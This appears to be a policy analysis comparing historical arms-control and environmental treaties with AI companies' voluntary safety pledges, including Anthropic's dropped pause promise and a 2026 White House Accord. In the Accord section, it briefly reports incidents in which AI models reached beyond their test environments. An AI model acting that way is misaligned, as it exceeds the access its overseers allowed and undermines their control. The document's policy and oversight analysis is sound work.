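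Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* reports that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects of any treaty in the analysis. It's hard to see how a promise to protect children would harm them. Nearly every country has ratified the convention, so researchers have almost no non-ratifying countries for comparison.

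### Five tests

This kind of statistical study won't be possible for frontier AI soon, because there are too few agreements and only two countries have leading developers. But the research suggests five questions that can be answered from public evidence, though the three views would treat the answers differently.

| Test | Realists | Institutionalists | The third view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule depart from the party's earlier plans? | Accept it, and expect "no" for great powers | Accept it | Accept it, and expect "yes" mainly for weaker parties |
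| Does the strongest party give something up? | Accept it as the hardest test | Count a "yes" in their favour, but don't think they need one | Use it to judge who benefits, not whether anyone is constrained |
| Does compliance outlast a change in interests or power? | Accept it, and expect "no" | Accept it, and sometimes expect "yes" | Accept it if the state that enforced the rule has lost power |
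| Can someone outside the party's control detect a breach? | Think it matters little if a lead is at stake | Treat it as essential in most cases | Ask who controls the inspectors |
| Does a breach cost anything? | Credit the power of whoever imposes the cost | Accept it, though managerial scholars doubt that punishment helps | Ask which states escape the cost |

The detection and cost tests show only that an agreement could constrain somebody. An agreement with excellent inspectors and heavy fines would not change behaviour if it capped training runs at a level nobody wanted to reach. Evidence that behaviour changed has to come from the other three tests.

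One test is to compare what a developer does with what it planned before the agreement. If a company has already paid for a data centre and then leaves half of it idle to stay under a cap, the cap has probably constrained it. But a government that expects negotiations may announce ambitious projects just to trade them away, so its stated plans may overstate what it would have built. A company may also scale back before an agreement takes effect because it knows the agreement is coming, so a comparison that starts on the day of signing would miss the change. Plans can change for unrelated reasons too. The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War required large cuts compared with earlier Soviet behaviour, but as Downs and colleagues point out, the political system that had built those weapons then ceased to exist. An AI developer that cancels a training run after signing may have run out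 of money.

One sign that an agreement changed behaviour is that the strongest party gave something up. A state that could have refused and kept its advantage is the least likely to have signed under pressure. But it may have changed its mind about the technology for other reasons, so the sacrifice is weak evidence without evidence of its earlier plans. An agreement that requires little of the strongest party can still constrain others, as Fuhrmann and Lupu's results suggest the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

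Von Stein thinks the IMF's Article VIII does little once the conditions that led a country to sign have changed, so a good test is whether a state keeps an agreement after its reasons for signing have gone. In AI, those reasons might disappear if a government hostile to regulation took office or a Chinese developer took the lead. Continued compliance can mislead, because a state may acquire a new reason to comply just as it loses the old one, or its officials may keep following a rule for a while out of habit. A collapse can mislead too, because an agreement that held for ten years and then failed may have constrained its members for most of that time. Governments signed the first international declaration on frontier AI in 2023, so few AI agreements are old enough to be tested this way.

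*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, says that an agreement's viability may depend on whether others can detect a significant violation in time and how they respond. A company's own report on its safety tests does not meet this standard, because the company decides what to include, but an inspector with access to its computing records might. Selection is a problem here too, because states accept inspection most easily when they have nothing to hide. The rules that are easiest to check may therefore be the least demanding.

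A penalty deters only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from cheating. If a developer would earn an extra $2 billion by skipping a required test and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be more than $8 billion. Even if the law allows a penalty that large, it can have no effect if officials are unwilling to impose it. A developer can also lose customers or government contracts over a breach, and these costs from outside the agreement are easy to overlook.

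The reasons a party gives for a breach need checking too. Managerial scholars often blame unclear rules or a lack of capacity, but Downs thinks both can be deliberate. Negotiators may leave a term vague because they couldn't agree on it, and a government may give its regulator too few staff because it doesn't want the rule to work. A party that breached by mistake should be willing to clarify the rule or pay for more inspectors once others point out the problem, so if it keeps delaying, it probably benefits from the confusion.

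## What happened to earlier treaties when power or interests shifted

Older treaties can show whether governments keep an agreement after their reasons for signing it have gone. Four of them resemble a limit on AI in different ways. The Washington Naval Treaty set numerical limits on the strongest weapon of its day. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty bound two hostile superpowers. The Biological Weapons Convention covers work that is easy to hide, and the Montreal Protocol constrained private companies through their governments.

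### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued large battleship programmes and Britain felt it had to keep up, though the race strained all three countries' finances. In February 1922 the three signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and limited any new one to 35,000 tons. An AI agreement could similarly limit both each country's stock of chips and the size of each training run.

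*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) reproduces the treaty, which names every ship each navy could keep.

| | Long-term cap (tons) | Capital ships kept at first | Ships scrapped or abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 (500,650 tons) | 30 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 22 (580,450 tons) | 23 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 (301,320 tons) | 17 |

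The Americans gave up a great deal. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 15 unfinished ships. The United States had already spent $330 million on them, according to a November 1921 newspaper held by the National Library of New Zealand. The final terms let it complete two of the 15. A December 1921 report in the same library lists 30 American ships for scrapping, 13 of them still under construction. The 30 ships totaled about 820,000 tons, more than the whole battle fleet the United States kept.

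Congress might have stopped some of the partly paid-for ships even without the treaty, so abandoning them is weaker evidence of constraint than it appears. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Senator William Borah tried to halt battleship building by cutting the navy's budget, and public support for disarmament pushed President Harding into calling the conference. Britain expected to come third in an unlimited race. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) concludes that a treaty seemed the only rational choice for all three powers.

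Before the Washington Naval Treaty, each government wanted to stop building warships only if the others did too, and Harding privately told Hughes that the United States would race if the talks failed. Keohane would call this cooperation rather than harmony, and it favours the institutionalist account of the 1920s over a realist reading in which the treaty recorded what everyone already wanted.

Power still shaped the terms. Japan's navy calculated that it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, but had to accept 60. American code-breakers were reading Japan's cables, so Hughes had a good idea of how little Tokyo would settle for. In return, Japan obtained a freeze on new bases and fortifications across much of the Pacific. The Americans gave up something they valued by agreeing to this, because their war plans relied on forward bases to defend the Philippines.

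The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Each government promised to tell the others when it laid down a new capital ship or aircraft carrier, and to report the ship's dimensions and displacement. A government could easily lie about a battleship's exact weight, even though it would struggle to hide the ship itself. Italy built cruisers well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit and reported them as legal.

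Cruisers were also the treaty's main gap. It limited the size and guns of each one, but not how many a navy could build, and the 10,000-ton maximum soon became the standard size. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. In 1925 the head of the American navy asked for more large cruisers, partly to make up for the missing bases. The three powers failed to agree on a limit in Geneva in 1927 and set one only in London in 1930, eight years after the original treaty. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives Japan's allowance as 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light ones. A compute cap that counted only pre-training would leave a similar gap.

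The London treaty limited Japan to little more than 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, which infuriated Japan's naval staff. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the Emperor's support to get it through. A gunman shot him six weeks later, and he eventually died of the wound. Over the next few years, opponents of the treaties drove their supporters out of influential posts in the navy. Japan then demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and on 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one country released all the others, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

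Realism explains only part of Japan's withdrawal. Japan left once the limits no longer suited the people running its navy, and nothing in the treaty could keep it in. But the balance of power had not shifted far enough in Japan's favour to explain the decision. Hamaguchi had warned that Japan could not win an arms race, and American and British leaders were sure they would win one. The bigger changes were in who made decisions in Tokyo and in what governments believed about spending and growth. In the 1920s they thought that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they had seen public spending revive growth. A theory that ignores what happens inside states cannot explain either change.

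### Missile defences and New START

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against each other's long-range missiles. A country that could shoot down a rival's missiles might risk striking first, and the rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Neither side gave up much at first, because the interceptors of the time worked poorly against a large attack. The United States closed its only site in 1976 after a few months of operation, even though the treaty allowed it.

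Finke points out that the treaty also covered technology that did not yet exist. This part constrained the parties more. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the text that would have permitted tests of space-based defences, but Congress refused to fund tests that violated the older reading. Satellites were the main way to detect breaches, and in 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Institutionalists can cite both episodes as support, although Mikhail Gorbachev may have given up the radar because he already wanted better relations with Washington.

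After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was far stronger than Russia, yet the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted another ten years. Keohane and Martin recommend studying cases like this. But the delay is only weak evidence that the treaty constrained the United States, which had no nationwide missile defence ready to deploy in the 1990s.

President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. According to Finke, Bush argued that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states, and that the Soviet collapse had changed the geopolitical situation. The treaty allowed withdrawal only if "extraordinary events" had endangered a country's supreme interests, but each party judged that for itself, and Russia lacked the power to contest the decision. The realist account explains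 this ending better, because the stronger party left when it wanted to build what the treaty banned.

Withdrawing from the ABM Treaty had some drawbacks for the United States. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II had never taken effect, which limited the loss. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences. By then the United States had deployed only 44 long-range interceptors. The ABM Treaty would have allowed 100 at one site, but it prohibited using them to defend the whole country, as the United States was doing.

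Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia did not let them resume. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation because of Western support for Ukraine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that both governments still said they would respect the numerical limits. But neither could verify the other's compliance as the treaty had intended.

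New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms did not allow a second extension. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while Russia and the United States talked. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, who had an obvious interest in blaming the Americans, told the state news agency that Washington was not officially discussing more warheads but was ready to add them quickly, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026) reported that Russia was still willing to stay within the old limits if the United States did too, but a source in the Russian foreign ministry told the newspaper that no talks were under way.

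If both countries have stayed within the limits, a realist would say the limits always matched what they wanted. An institutionalist could answer that years of inspections had shown each side what the other had, which gave both less reason to build up quickly. Ten months is too short to tell which explanation is right, and without inspectors, outsiders might not know whether either country had started adding warheads.

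The reasons nobody has replaced the treaty are clearer. The United States wants an agreement that includes China, but China insists that the United States and Russia make large cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Russia says that any wider deal should cover Britain and France. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A limit between two powers became harder to renew once a third country's arsenal mattered, and an American and Chinese limit on AI could run into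 the same trouble if another country caught up.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty required little of the United States, because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union still had a programme, which it secretly expanded instead of giving up. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise.

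Wasil and colleagues explain that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process and relies on consultation and on what states choose to share. In 1979, an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention after it collapsed.

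That was 14 years after the ban took effect. In the repeated game between two racing states, with the same payoffs and one period per year, a 14-year delay makes restraint worthwhile only for a government that values next year at least 95 per cent as much as this year. Few governments are that patient, and this government could also expect no set penalty if anyone found out.

The Soviet programme is weak evidence for choosing between the two schools, because institutionalists would expect cheating where nobody can check, and realists would expect a great power to cheat when it thinks it can gain. Later events favour the realists more. Members spent years negotiating ways to verify the ban, but in 2001 the United States, the strongest member, rejected the result. It judged inspection too intrusive even though it knew the Soviet Union had cheated on a huge scale. Wasil and colleagues attribute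 the rejection to fears of exposing proprietary information, which American drug companies had plenty of.

The convention now has 189 parties, and Finke finds that none has ever used its withdrawal clause. This is poor evidence that the convention constrains states, since a state that can cheat undetected has no need to leave. The ban did not stop the government that most wanted such weapons, though it may have discouraged others that were only mildly interested.

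### CFCs: binding companies through governments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts gases that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989 and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Poorer countries got ten more years. Governments signed the treaty, but the burden fell on a few chemical companies, the largest of which was DuPont, an American firm. Each government had to limit what its own producers made, as it would under a treaty on AI.

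In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler suggest that the Montreal Protocol, which many people regard as the most successful environmental treaty ever, may have been largely symbolic in the late 1980s because it wrote down cuts that governments were already prepared to make. They studied CFC emissions across dozens of countries in that period, before the treaty required any reductions. Richer countries cut more, as Murdoch and Sandler would expect if each country had simply weighed its own costs and benefits.

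American policy fits that finding. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that further cuts would be worth far more to Americans than they cost, even if no other country joined. DuPont had reason to prefer a worldwide rule to an American one that did not apply to its European competitors.

Still, the treaty could have had an effect before it was signed. Governments began negotiating in 1986 and signed in 1987, so companies could see limits coming and may have started adapting early. DuPont, for example, dropped most of its work on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely. The prospect of domestic rules could have had the same effect, so this timing does not prove that the treaty was responsible.

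Murdoch and Sandler's finding also covers only the cheap first cuts. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline forward to 1996. The members also created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so those countries lost more trade as others joined. The economist Scott Barrett credits these restrictions with much of the treaty's success. If the treaty had made no difference, it would be hard to explain why almost every poor country gave up a cheap and useful chemical.

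The protocol has also recovered from breaches. Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline after its economy collapsed, and it closed its last CFC plants around 2000 with foreign money. This is the kind of failure Chayes and Chayes describe. A later breach looks more like cheating, at least by companies. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used air measurements to trace at least 40 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

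China closed the illegal plants even though it had become far more powerful since joining the protocol and nobody threatened it with force. This supports the institutionalist reading, as do the later and deeper cuts. But good substitutes existed by then, so Beijing gave up little by closing the plants. The protocol is the best evidence of constraint among these treaties, but it also required its members to give up the least once the new chemicals were on sale.

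### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI changes much faster than anything these treaties limited. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference on new technology eight years after it took effect. A battleship took roughly three or four years to build, so two years' notice of withdrawal gave rivals time to respond before the departing country could finish new ships. Finke cites a frontier data centre that a company built in about four months, and the gap between American and Chinese models is also a matter of months. Finke contrasts AI's exponential progress with ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear. Governments could start in 1985 with an ozone convention that required no cuts and add limits later. If they did the same with AI, the models they meant to control could be out of date before the first limit applied.

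A cap on compute would also leave developers free to improve in other ways. The naval limits had this effect in the United States, where admirals who couldn't have new battleships or Pacific bases put more thought into aircraft carriers and long-range submarines. Both helped defeat Japan. AI researchers can change direction more quickly than a navy because developing a better algorithm doesn't require heavy construction.

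The limits on battleships and missile defences applied to weapons that governments bought for themselves and that earned no money. Finance ministers welcomed the loss of the ships, and governments cut their naval budgets as soon as they had signed. A limit on frontier AI would stop private companies from making a product they sell, and it could slow growth in the rest of the economy. Realists would expect governments to resist such a limit much harder, and the United States' refusal to allow inspections of its drug companies supports that view.

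The Montreal Protocol restricted private companies, but CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business and it could sell the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable substitute to sell. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever formal condition would lift a limit, whether or not the danger had passed. They would also have good reason to lobby their governments to leave the agreement.

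## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

No treaty yet limits what frontier developers may build, so the best evidence of how they respond to limits is whether they have kept their own promises. These should be easier to keep than a treaty, because companies choose whether to make them and face no legal penalty for breaking them. If companies have still broken them, that would be a bad sign for anything stricter. Compliance would be weaker evidence, since a company can promise what it already does.

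### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

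In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

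The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each had 67, Nvidia had 50 and Apple came last with 13. Even OpenAI fell short on reporting its models' limitations and on giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them passed because they made no such models. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues also report an average of 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure matches their scores for individual companies. The second-lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

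Judging by the individual questions, companies most readily kept promises that also helped their business. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

These scores may understate compliance. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well and say nothing about it, because a description of its defences might help a thief. The 17 per cent therefore measures disclosure more than security. Still, for each question about weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have said more.

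The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if other conduct worked against it. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is much harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which is the selection problem again. They recommend that companies report what they have done about a promise six months after making it, partly to show whether their behaviour changed.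 The agreements with the AI Safety Institute are the most plausible case of constraint, because the institute did not exist when the first companies signed. But OpenAI and Anthropic might have welcomed government testers even without the promises.

### The promise to set thresholds

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which could have required much more of them. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not reduce the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. For example, a company might decide that a model crosses a threshold if it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company would then have to add effective safeguards or stop developing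 and deploying the model.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not. Publishing a framework is the part of the commitment that takes the least effort and is easiest for outsiders to check.

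Chinese developers may be working on safety even though their frameworks are missing. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that also covers the misuse of AI in high-risk areas. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. Some of this testing would have happened without a pledge, because Chinese regulations have required security assessments of public-facing models since 2023.

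Even after publishing a framework, the company still makes the important decisions. It chooses the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite them later.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with the safeguards needed for models of a given capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

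On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up this promise. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy also introduces reports every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models, and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Outside experts must review the risk reports in some circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models required this at the time. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

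Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models appeared before the studies finished. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

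Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would defeat the purpose.

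One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change to its policy before breaking the old one. But he argues that people had relied on the old promise, and that abandoning it made future trust harder between companies and with governments. He also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Treaties have a similar weakness when a new government inherits its predecessor's promises.

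Anthropic is probably right that competition made the promise very hard to keep, and that also made the promise a weak constraint. In the game between two racing states, a player that holds back alone gets 0 in each period but would get 1 by racing. A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do agrees to accept the 0 if they race. The reversal is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would obey a limit that also bound OpenAI and Google. Anthropic now says it wants industry-wide rules, but it gives up little by saying so while nobody is offering them.

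The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct while the cost of complying was reasonable. The company credits the policy with better filters for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, part of a set of safeguards it introduced in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. It then changed the policy before its models reached the levels where the safeguards might have cost too much. This fits Downs and colleagues' finding that promises without penalties tend to last only while they require little change in behavior.

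Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive announced the pause on 30 November in an essay that also proposed federal legislation. The pause doesn't apply to training, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But delaying a product means giving up revenue, and Anthropic did so after it had dropped its promise to pause. Its leaders' view of the danger therefore probably matters more than the written commitment did.

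### The White House Accord

Seven months after dropping its own promise, Anthropic joined its rivals in signing a much weaker one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea for the accord, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, then circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the text, but neither company signed.

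Companies that write their own rules are unlikely to include anything they would hate to do. The Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the accord's steps.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the accord's text. The first of the accord's four layers is "robust internal controls" against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. These controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects that phrase to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached beyond their test environments. The other three layers are the internal team, the outside auditor and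 the board committee.

The signatories say only that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The official's team negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

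That criticism is slightly too harsh about the wording, because the Accord ends with the firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But it doesn't specify how robust the controls must be or how independent the auditor must be, and there is no penalty for doing nothing. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

The first deadlines came nine weeks later. On 3 December 2026 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

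| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting on compliance, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting on time. The auditors have no stated deadline and no stated duty to publish their findings. The dates are still an improvement, because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one.

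Companies showed little sign of changed conduct by early December, since none of the deadlines had arrived. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, but Amodei describes that as a unilateral commitment, so the Accord probably didn't cause it. Change is more likely at companies that have done less in the past, such as Nvidia, which scored only 50 per cent on the 2023 promises, and xAI, which never signed them.

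### How the pledges do on the five tests

None of the four pledges does well on the tests that could show a change in behaviour.

| Test | 2023 commitments | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's promise to pause | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it depart from earlier plans? | Perhaps on government access to models | Some companies wrote new frameworks | It would have, at the higher levels | Perhaps on auditors and board committees |
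| Does the strongest party give something up? | Very little | Only if its own threshold stops a model | Its place in the race, if the promise had ever applied | Very little |
| Does it outlast a change in interests? | Unknown | Doubtful | No | Too early to say |
| Can outsiders detect a breach? | Only from what companies publish | They can see a missing framework, but not a missing safeguard | They saw the policy change, but could not check the thresholds | Through an auditor the company hires |
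| Does a breach cost anything? | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |

The 2023 commitments formally remained in place after the change of government because the withdrawal of Biden's executive order did not cancel them. But Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before Biden left office, so their scores don't show whether companies kept the commitments after the administration that had requested them was gone.

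If Anthropic's new policy no longer promises to stop when the company can't make a model safe, Anthropic may also have abandoned the central promise it made in Seoul. Anthropic could respond that the Seoul commitments let each company define intolerable risk for itself. No court or committee has the authority to settle the dispute, whereas a state accused of breaking a treaty would at least have to answer to the other parties.

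The Accord's auditors could be a real advance, but much depends on who chooses them and what they are allowed to see. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to common standards and can be sued if they approve false accounts. AI auditors under the Accord do not yet have equivalent standards or liability, so a company could hire a lenient one and still meet the December deadline.

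Companies also seem to lose little by breaking a promise. Seven months after Anthropic changed its policy, its leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Investors may not care much about a safety pledge, or may even prefer a company without one. Employees could care more. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, so a broken promise might hurt the company most in hiring.

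### What pledges can still achieve

A company's pledge can matter even if the company doesn't keep it, because other companies and legislators may copy it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but thezvi, who thinks the company broke its word, also gives it credit for this.

Amodei's explanation is competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. If he is right, rivalry between developers can sometimes raise standards as well as lower them. This probably works best for practices that cost companies little to copy, unlike a long pause in training.

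Some of the frameworks' content has since become law. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. But it lets developers choose the precautions, so it does not require the part of Anthropic's promise that the company dropped under competitive pressure.

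Pledges can also be a way to put off legislation. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but gives no date. Its signatories and supporters already disagree about its purpose. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, the adviser who opposes a slowdown, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress takes Sacks's view, the Accord could leave developers less constrained than they would be without it.

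Written promises also give critics a standard to hold companies to. Without one, Wang and colleagues could not have scored 16 companies, and nobody could have counted the missing Seoul frameworks. Precise promises are more useful to critics than vague ones. Researchers can argue for years about whether a company has done enough at "empowering trust and safety teams", as the 2023 text puts it. A promise to have an auditor is easier to check, because on 1 January 2027 a journalist will be able to ask six companies for the auditor's name.

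## Where AI developers are bound by law

A developer risks bad publicity if it breaks a pledge, but it can be fined or lose access to a market if it breaks a law. The EU, China and California already have laws that cover the most capable models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. A treaty on AI would need laws like these to bind the companies.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is in this group if it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. Developers can try to rebut this, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold if it considers them equally capable. The Act also covers American and Chinese companies if they offer their models in the EU.

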